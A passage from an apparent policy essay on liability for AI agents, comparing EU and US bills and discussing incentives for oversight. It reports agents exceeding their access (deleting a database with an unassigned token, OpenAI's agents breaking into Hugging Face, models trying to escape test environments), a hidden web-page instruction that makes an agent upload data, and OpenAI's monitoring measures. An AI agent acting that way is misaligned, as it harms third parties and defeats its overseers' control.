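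The bill defines "design" to include the choice of training data and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the system. A developer therefore could not argue that its design was sound and that only the model's surprising behaviour was at fault. This remains defect liability because the claimant must show fault in the system or the developer, and the agent's act alone is not enough.

For design claims, the bill copies much of the third Restatement. The claimant must prove a reasonable alternative design unless the existing one is "manifestly unreasonable", and a jury may infer a defect from a malfunction. But the alternative-design requirement refers to the first route (careless design) and not to the fourth (strict liability). The text therefore doesn't settle whether a claim under the fourth route needs a safer alternative. A claimant could argue that it doesn't, and a developer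 would answer that this reading makes the requirement pointless.

Harm would include financial and reputational injury, along with emotional distress, physical injury and damage to other property, so the economic loss rule would not apply to these claims. Sebastian Heyneman, who paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend Davos after his agent agreed to a sponsorship, could seek that money from the agent's developer if he proved a defect. The accounting firm's client, if a private individual, could sue over the leaked file.

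PocketOS might still have no claim. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", and its definition of a claimant includes companies. But section 301, which lists who may sue, names only the US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Read literally, it leaves out a company whose database an agent has deleted. A company could argue that the headings and definition show a broader purpose, but to agree, a court would have to add words to the list. If Congress wants to let businesses sue, it should add them to section 301.

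A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Choosing the developer's own "never ask" setting would be neither, because the developer authorised it. A deployer could also be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then seek repayment from it. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss the claim against a deployer that did nothing wrong. The accounting firm could therefore escape the federal claim, though its client could still sue it under state law for breach of confidence.

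The bill would make contract terms that "unreasonably" limit liability unenforceable, which could undo the $480 cap on a $40-a-month agent. It would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep stronger protections. It would apply to harm that occurred before it became law, if the victim sued afterwards.

PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still with the Senate Judiciary Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

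### When nobody meant to hack

The attack on Hugging Face led to a different kind of proposal because it raised the possibility that no one had broken hacking laws. Gabriel Weil, who would apply the rule for dangerous activities to advanced AI, warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, and that "no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

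Prosecutors would struggle to use the federal hacking statute because Justice Department policy requires them to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Leonard Bailey, who formerly led the department's computer-crime cybersecurity unit, would not rely on the statute in its current form. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the reports on the incident would read like an indictment if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent".

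Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees with the pessimists. He thinks only the first company whose agents did this could plead ignorance. That is a good answer to a claim that the harm was unforeseeable, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty over knowledge that LASST also faces in its suit.

Weil's warning is strongest for crimes. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Ohm himself told the senators that consumer protection law and state tort law could hold AI companies to account in civil courts. Hugging Face could at least bring a negligence claim. But if the developer had been careful and the agent caused only financial loss, the victim might have no one to sue.

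Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal hacking statute. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes the bill's two main rules. An agent's operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. A developer would face the same liability if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases.

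Before the announcement, Hawley had spoken of liability for "reckless" design, but the developer rule as reported sets a standard closer to ordinary carelessness. That is a low threshold for a crime, which usually requires more than a failure to take reasonable care. Bailey also doubts that amending the statute would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies.

The developer rule is very close to a design-defect claim, placed in a hacking statute. The prosecutor or plaintiff would argue that the developer left out safeguards, as California does in its suit against OpenAI, and would not need to show that anyone meant to enter a computer. The developer would be liable for its own omission, although the penalty would be for the agent's hack.

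The bill probably wouldn't help much outside break-ins. The studio's agent had permission to delete files, and the email agent had permission to send messages. PocketOS is a harder case because its agent used a token that PocketOS had created but that nobody had given the agent for the task.

Reports differ on whether the bill has been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that the senators had announced plans to introduce it. Hawley's press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, uses the word "announced".

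### Liability despite reasonable care

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm their agents cause. By Stanciuc's account, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The draft would therefore cover harm caused by a careful developer's agent, which the Hawley-Murphy bill does not address.

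How far the draft departs from existing law depends on whether the victim has to prove a defect. If so, it resembles the EU's rule and the fourth route in the AI LEAD Act. If the victim only has to show that the agent caused the harm, the developer would be liable for the agent's conduct much as an employer is liable for an employee's, and the law would come close to direct attribution. The bill that Trahan eventually introduces will also have to specify which harms it covers and how it affects state law.

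Ohm would go less far. He suggested strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. He also suggested giving consumers a new right to sue under the hacking statute.

Other proposals leave the question open or answer it the opposite way. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act concerns technical standards for proving an agent's identity and what its user has authorised. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, lists liability for an agent's mistakes among the questions it raises, giving the example of an agent that is asked for "a good hotel in New York" and books one that costs much more than the user expected. Better records of consent would still help a court decide whose act the booking was.

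The RISE Act, another bill before the U.S. Senate, would give developers conditional immunity for errors that arise when professionals use their AI to serve clients. If accountants count as professionals and tidying a mailbox counts as serving clients, the accounting firm's client might be able to sue the firm but not the developer.

### What the White House wants

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Former White House AI czar David Sacks has also argued that existing liability law works better than new rules. Eastland expects this approach to lead to fights over who pays (*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026).

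The administration also wants to limit the same lawsuits. Its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, published on 20 March 2026, recommends that state law not hold developers responsible for unlawful acts that third parties commit with their models, according to Tran's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (2026). The Fulcrum adds that the framework advises Congress against open-ended liability. The framework also calls for a single national standard that would override, or preempt, state laws on AI development. Because most American tort law is state law, a broad override could remove many of the claims on which Bessent's argument relies. The framework would let states keep enforcing laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

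How the recommendation applies to agents depends largely on what counts as someone else's unlawful use. It would protect the developer of an agent that a criminal directs to break into a bank. It wouldn't protect OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. It also shouldn't affect the studio's claim, because nobody used the agent unlawfully there.

The difficult case is an attacker who hides an instruction on a web page that makes a firm's agent upload its customer list. The developer could call this a third party's unlawful use, and the firm could answer that it is suing over a missing safeguard. Tran foresees this dispute and thinks that specific duties, such as California's rule that companion chatbots must have crisis protocols, would probably survive such a law. A broader duty of ongoing monitoring of how people use a system would be easier to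 challenge as punishing developers for users' conduct. On that reasoning, a state rule requiring confirmation before an agent uploads files would be more likely to survive than one requiring developers to prevent misuse.

Congress has not adopted the framework, and drafts differ on preemption. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. The act would override some state AI laws but let states provide greater protection. Roll Call (2026) reported in June on a bipartisan House draft, supported by Trahan, that proposed overriding state laws for three years.

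### The rules compared

The last row gives each rule's answer to the question of attribution.

| | EU Directive 2024/2853 | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Manufacturers, including AI developers and component makers, and sometimes importers or sellers | Developers, and deployers that modify or misuse the system or stand in for an absent developer | Developers and operators of agents | Developers |
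| Standard | A defect, without proof of carelessness | Carelessness, a broken promise, or a dangerous defect despite all care | For developers, no reasonable safeguards plus actual or expected knowledge of hacking ability; for operators, knowledge that the agent will recklessly cause damage | Liability despite reasonable care |
| Harms covered | Injury, private property and private data | Injury, other property, money, reputation and distress | Damage and loss from hacking | Depends on the final text |
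| Who may sue | Individuals | Individuals and federal or state attorneys general | Federal and state attorneys general, and probably victims | Third parties harmed by an agent |
| Effect on state or national law | Replaces national product liability rules but leaves contract and fault claims | Overrides only conflicting state law | No override reported | Depends on the final text |
| Status in early December 2026 | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | In a Senate committee | Announced on 1 October 2026 | Draft |
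| Is the agent's act the developer's own? | No | No | No, but the developer can be punished for the agent's hack | Possibly, if no defect is needed |

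## How would liability change what developers do about oversight and safety?

The European and American rules differ on whether a careful developer still has to pay for accidents. This difference matters before anyone is harmed, because a developer that expects to pay has a reason to prevent accidents. Its response depends on which accidents it expects to pay for and what a court is likely to treat as evidence against it.

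### Care, and how much the agent does

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Steven Shavell, 1980) analyzes how each rule affects the care people take in an activity and how much of it they do.

Suppose the builder of an email agent can add a confirmation step that costs $0.10 a session and cuts the agent's average harm to outsiders from $2.00 a session to $0.40. (These figures are invented, as are those in the later examples.) Under strict liability, the builder's cost is $2.00 a session without the step and $0.50 with it. Under negligence, a court would consider it careless to omit a ten-cent step that prevents $1.60 of harm, so the builder pays $2.00 without the step and $0.10 with it. The builder therefore adds the step under either rule.

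Negligence and strict liability lead to different amounts of activity. Suppose that tidying a folder of old newsletters is worth $0.25 to a customer after the costs of computing and the confirmation step, but the session still causes $0.40 of harm on average. Under negligence, a careful builder owes nothing for that harm, so the session goes ahead and society loses $0.15. Under strict liability, the builder has to add the $0.40 to the price, and the customer doesn't buy the session.

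Shavell's result depends on who the victims are. Customers who understand a product's risks consider them before buying, but outsiders like the accounting firm's client have no such choice. The economic case for strict liability is therefore stronger when the victim is an outsider than when it is a customer like PocketOS. Liability can also affect how careful victims are. A studio that expects the builder to pay for any lost file may stop keeping backups, unless the rule reduces its award when it is careless.

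Most design-defect claims work like negligence here, so they give a developer with a reasonable design no further reason to reduce the errors that remain. Courts can also easily notice a missing confirmation step, but they would struggle to decide whether a developer should have spent another six months finding out why its model ignores instructions. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to do that research without a court having to decide how much is enough. I think this is the best economic argument for strict liability for agents, because much of the relevant care takes place in training.

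### Companies that cannot pay

Liability gives a company little reason to prevent a loss it could never pay for, a problem Shavell analyzed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a small developer's agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $50 million of harm, and a safeguard costing $100,000 a year would cut that chance to 0.2 per cent. The safeguard would prevent an average of $400,000 of harm a year, so the developer ought to buy it, but liability can't make the developer lose more than it owns.

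| Builder's assets | Saving from the safeguard under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Who buys it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $16,000 | $20,000 | Nobody |
| $11 million | $88,000 | $110,000 | Only a builder facing negligence |
| $50 million | $400,000 | $500,000 | Both |

Negligence does better in the middle row because a developer that buys the safeguard avoids all liability, whereas under strict liability it still pays for accidents that happen despite it. Strict liability therefore has a weakness where the possible harm is largest relative to the company's size.

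Insurance could help, since an insurer that charges less for safer agents gives even a small builder a reason to make its agent safer. But insurers have to be willing to sell it, and in January 2026 Verisk, whose forms many American insurers use, released standard wording that lets them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. According to Carrier Management (2026), one form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which applies to any model that can create "content or responses", including code. An agent built on a language model seems to fit that definition even when the harm comes from a deleted file rather than anything it wrote.

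Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a lawyer who handles insurance disputes as saying in July that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these forms. Those requests don't show how many policies now contain the exclusions. The law firm Fenwick says that cyber and technology errors-and-omissions policies could cover some AI failures without mentioning AI, but that insurers are replacing this ambiguity with explicit terms, which exclude AI failures more often than they cover them.

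Even the largest developers may be unable to insure themselves fully against a severe AI incident. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Its insurance had already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). For a disaster on that scale, the threat of a lawsuit is a poor substitute for rules that apply beforehand.

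### Prodigy's moderators

Making companies liable for what they control can lead them to control less. In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, posted a message on its Money Talk bulletin board accusing the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president of fraud. Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy for libel.

In 1991, a federal court refused to hold the online service CompuServe liable for a newsletter it carried without reviewing, comparing it to a library or a bookshop. Its rival Prodigy advertised itself as a family service, published content guidelines, used software to screen out offensive words and appointed "board leaders" who could delete posts. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge held that these choices made Prodigy a publisher. Moderating its boards therefore left Prodigy more exposed to liability than CompuServe. Congress enacted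 Section 230 the next year partly to reverse that result.

Direct attribution could create a similar problem for AI developers, since a developer whose staff can take over a customer's agent may count as its user. The component rule adds risk for a model developer that helps builders with safety. A cautious lawyer might advise the developer to monitor customers' agents less and give up any power to stop them.

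Avoiding oversight would be bad advice for a developer worried about defect liability. Prodigy faced a dilemma over moderating content because CompuServe's hands-off approach was legally safe, but an AI developer that does nothing has no equivalent protection. If a reasonable developer would have included a way to stop the agent, leaving it out is the basis of the claim. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a developer that can still send updates also remains responsible for defects that appear later.

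Section 230 is a possible model for addressing the rest of the problem. A legislature could provide that monitoring an agent for safety, or stopping it, does not by itself make a company the agent's user. The provision would need to be narrow enough that a developer could still face a negligence claim for monitoring badly.

### The cost of finding out

Testing and monitoring also produce evidence that can be used against a company. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, studied how this affects monitoring in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Companies often have to pay for crimes their employees commit. Monitoring discourages those crimes, but it also uncovers some that prosecutors would have missed. If the second effect is larger, a company saves money by monitoring less, and a heavier fine can lead it to cut monitoring further.

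The same arithmetic can apply to agents. Suppose a company's agents enter outsiders' computers 100 times a year, and victims can prove 20 of these entries. Monitoring would cut the entries to 50, but its records would let victims prove 40. At $100,000 for each proven entry, monitoring would halve the harm but raise the company's liability from $2 million to $4 million. If the damages per entry doubled, monitoring would add $4 million to the company's liability instead of $2 million.

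Arlen and Reinier Kraakman proposed a solution in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). Companies would face high liability by default, and much lower liability if they monitored, reported what they found and cooperated with investigators. If the company in the example paid only a quarter as much for entries that it found and reported, it would owe $1 million with monitoring. It would then monitor if that cost less than $1 million a year.

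The discount suits civil penalties and punitive damages better than compensation, because a victim's loss is the same whether or not the company reports it. Negligence law already removes part of the problem, since a company is not excused if its ignorance was careless. The problem is greatest under rules that require actual knowledge, such as California's computer crime law, because a company that never looked has a better defence.

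Jorge Monroy of the consultancy Verdict Insight Partners expects that jurors may treat unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable evidence of poor safeguards, and he advises companies to document their risk controls, according to a summary of his views in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*. If he is right, having no records would be risky for a company facing a jury.

Since the Hugging Face attack, the nonprofit LASST has used OpenAI's published reports in its lawsuit, the kind of consequence Arlen's model predicts. But OpenAI kept publishing. On 16 September 2026, the company released six reports and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will disclose cases of unwanted model behaviour. The framework is voluntary, so the company could abandon it if the reports became too useful to plaintiffs.

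Outside investigators also saw only part of the evidence. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research had six days on site, that OpenAI limited them to one part of the incident, and that it had not preserved about 10 per cent of the agents' logs. Kahn doesn't report why. Fear of lawsuits could explain these limits, but so could secrecy about unreleased models or, for the logs, carelessness.

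### Who takes the blame for a click

An approval step can protect the user, the builder, or both. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but in Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology.

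Elish discusses Air France flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in June 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information. They stalled the aircraft and it crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Elish argues that the emphasis on pilot error drew attention away from automation that had left the crew with little practice at flying by hand.

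A user who approves an agent's fortieth request of the morning is in a similar but much less dramatic position. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors a year, each costing its user $10,000, and the builder is liable for the full $1 million. The builder adds an approval step, but users mostly click through it, and it stops only ten errors. If jurors put 60 per cent of the blame for the other 90 on the users who approved them, the builder's liability falls to $360,000. The approval step has reduced the harm by 10 per cent and the builder's liability by 64 per cent.

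Contracts can have the same effect. Anthropic's commercial terms make the customer responsible for evaluating whether outputs suit its purpose. According to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, the company has emphasised that investment recommendations and client communications in its product for financial advisers remain subject to human review. Relying on human review makes more sense for a recommendation that an adviser has time to read than for an action that an agent completes in nine seconds.

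Courts have ways to limit this effect. The jury in *Benavides* assigned most of the blame to the driver and still made Tesla pay its share. Under the third Restatement's commentary, a warning is no substitute for a reasonable design that would remove the danger, and judges could apply the same reasoning to approval requests. Developers should have to show that these requests work, which they could test by inserting harmful ones into simulated sessions and counting how many users refuse them. If nine in ten users approve a deletion they should have stopped, an undo window is the better design.

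### Fixes as evidence

A company might hesitate to repair a product if a jury could treat the repair as an admission. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence addresses this worry. When a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, a plaintiff can't use it to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. But the plaintiff can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that.

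California takes a different view in strict liability cases. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the plaintiff blamed an accident on the aluminium gearbox of a Scout off-road vehicle. The manufacturer later switched to malleable iron, and the California Supreme Court allowed the jury to hear about the change. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would keep selling a dangerous product, and invite many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence out of one case. California still excludes evidence of later repairs when it is offered to prove negligence.

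The reasoning in *Ault* applies well to hosted agents. A builder that leaves a known fault in place keeps exposing every customer to it, so its future liability should usually outweigh the cost of helping one past plaintiff by fixing it. Rule 407 matters more for a fault that rarely causes harm, because the builder expects few new claims.

The difference could affect Michael Lines, who alleges that an updated ChatGPT declined a request much like one it had earlier granted. If the update addressed the problem he complains of, he could use it to prove a strict liability claim in a California court, but in federal court he would normally have to wait for OpenAI to deny that such a change was feasible. Rule 407 also generally gives safety investigations less protection than repairs. Federal courts have generally held that an investigation into what went wrong is not a repair, so a plaintiff may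 be able to use a company's frank report on an incident even when the rule excludes the fix.

### Evidence from other industries

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, tested whether liability discourages innovation, as opponents of strict liability often warn. It compared American manufacturers with different expected liability costs. Low and moderate costs went with more spending on research and more new products, while very high costs went with less. At the average level in the sample, liability was associated with a 15 per cent increase in research spending relative to sales. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which is consistent with companies responding to design claims. But other differences between the companies could explain part of these results.

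Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied something closer to a natural experiment in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Around 1990, a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars defending them. DuPont and other suppliers then restricted sales to implant makers. Galasso and Luo found that after this, implant patents fell by about a third relative to patents for other medical technologies, while the suppliers' own polymer patents showed no significant decline.

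Like DuPont, a model developer supplies a general-purpose input to products that others design. Liability for every builder's mistakes could lead it to refuse risky customers, such as hospitals. But implants were a tiny part of DuPont's business, while agents are central to AI companies' plans, so a model developer has far more reason to stay in the market and make its product safer.

More liability doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents. A 1994 US law protected makers of small aircraft from most lawsuits once a plane was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that planes became less likely to crash after that age, because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. A deployer that controls an agent's access to its accounts might also take more care if it could recover less from the developer, which is a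 reason to reduce a careless deployer's award.

Publicity can also affect what companies do about safety. Galasso and Luo's *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021) found that companies developed more technology to reduce radiation after heavy press coverage of patients who had received excessive radiation from CT scanners. The study attributes this to a change in how people saw the risk, not to a new liability rule.

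These results apply only imperfectly to software. They mostly concern physical injuries, and they measure patents or research spending rather than safety. Software makers can also repair a product for every customer at once, which should make prevention cheaper than in manufacturing. But American software companies have faced little product liability for purely financial losses, so there is no comparable record of how they respond to it. The polymer case is the most useful warning for agents because it shows how one supplier's legal risk can affect other companies' products.

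### What AI companies have done

AI companies take the legal risk seriously. Anthropic's *S-1*, the public registration document for its share sale, is dated 26 October 2026. According to Almazora, it warns of product liability, negligence, consumer protection and failure-to-warn claims over the outputs of Anthropic's models and the actions of its agents, and says that whether AI systems are products or services is still an open question. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that a draft Reuters had seen in September said the liability caps in Anthropic's contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over agents. The draft also raised the question of when an agent's action binds the person or organisation that deployed it.

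These statements are weak evidence about developers' behaviour. Companies selling shares must disclose significant risks, and investors can sue over omissions, so lawyers have a strong incentive to list many risks. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. The filing shows that Anthropic's lawyers considered liability for agents, but it doesn't show that liability changed how anyone designs them.

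OpenAI has made more concrete changes. Before the Hugging Face attack, it monitored mainly the internal use of its most advanced models and its largest reinforcement learning runs, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes what it announced in August:

- Monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as the company's Sol model. For Astra, a more powerful model then in development, it covers every use of tools.
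- Automated classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI reviewers.
- The target is to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- The extra work adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models being monitored.

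OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic made similar changes after its own models entered outside systems during tests. It paused some high-risk evaluations and training, added classifiers that stop a model trying to leave its test environment, and tightened its requirements for outside evaluators, according to Kahn.

Liability may have contributed to these changes, but the evidence for that is thin. OpenAI announced its measures in August, and LASST did not sue until 29 September, the day before Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported the case. A company can act on lawsuits it expects, and fifteen state attorneys general had already written to OpenAI about possible violations. But other pressures were at least as strong:

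- OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). It had decided that Astra might pose a critical cybersecurity risk, and its own safety policy committed it to pausing in that case.
- Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out.
- Members of Congress were calling for new controls, according to an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished.
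- The companies had an engineering reason to act, since a model that attacks other people's servers during a test has also made the test useless.

Anthropic delayed training its next model by more than a month, but this is even harder to attribute to liability for agents, because Almazora reports that the company used the time to better protect its models and other intellectual property from theft.

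Products will be better evidence of liability's effect than announcements. Once the EU's Directive applies, researchers could check whether builders give European consumers safer default settings than Americans get for the same agent, although this comparison would miss the effect if a builder used the safer settings everywhere. Rivals' practices could also affect a developer's liability. OpenAI has shown that continuous monitoring is possible at a known cost, and a plaintiff could cite that against a developer that doesn't use it. Courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried them.

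### Rewarding logs, staged permissions and incident reports

Current law does more to protect existing logs than to encourage companies to create them. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can penalise a company that loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit, but the harshest penalties require that the company intended to deprive the other side of them. The EU's presumption of a defect applies when a company withholds evidence "at its disposal", which doesn't obviously include a log it never made. If courts presumed that a missing log of an irreversible action would have hurt the developer's case, the developer would save money by recording deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. It should not have to log everything, since complete logs of an email agent would create a privacy risk.

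Staged permissions let an agent do more as it proves reliable. An agent might at first be allowed only to read files, then to move them to a recoverable folder, and later to delete them permanently. This design helps a developer under the risk-utility test, because the developer can show that it reduced the danger without burdening users much. It helps less under California's consumer-expectation test, which excludes such evidence, although an agent that starts with few powers should surprise fewer people. Comparative fault also gives deployers a reason not to skip the stages.

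Incident reports need the most protection, because a developer that publishes one shows plaintiffs its mistakes. Aviation offers a partial model. Federal law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages, though the parties can still use its investigators' factual findings. The Board can also demand evidence, a power Kahn wants an AI regulator to have. Kahn cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who thinks the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer could limit a crash investigation as OpenAI limited METR and Redwood.

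A similar rule for AI could keep a regulator's conclusions out of damages suits while leaving the logs available to victims. Lower civil penalties for developers that report promptly would follow Arlen and Kraakman's advice without reducing victims' compensation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and a regulator could also request those documents. The protection should not extend to what a company does after it reports. If a developer discloses that an agent escaped and then repeats the same test in the same environment, a victim of the second escape should be able to use the first as evidence of what the developer knew.
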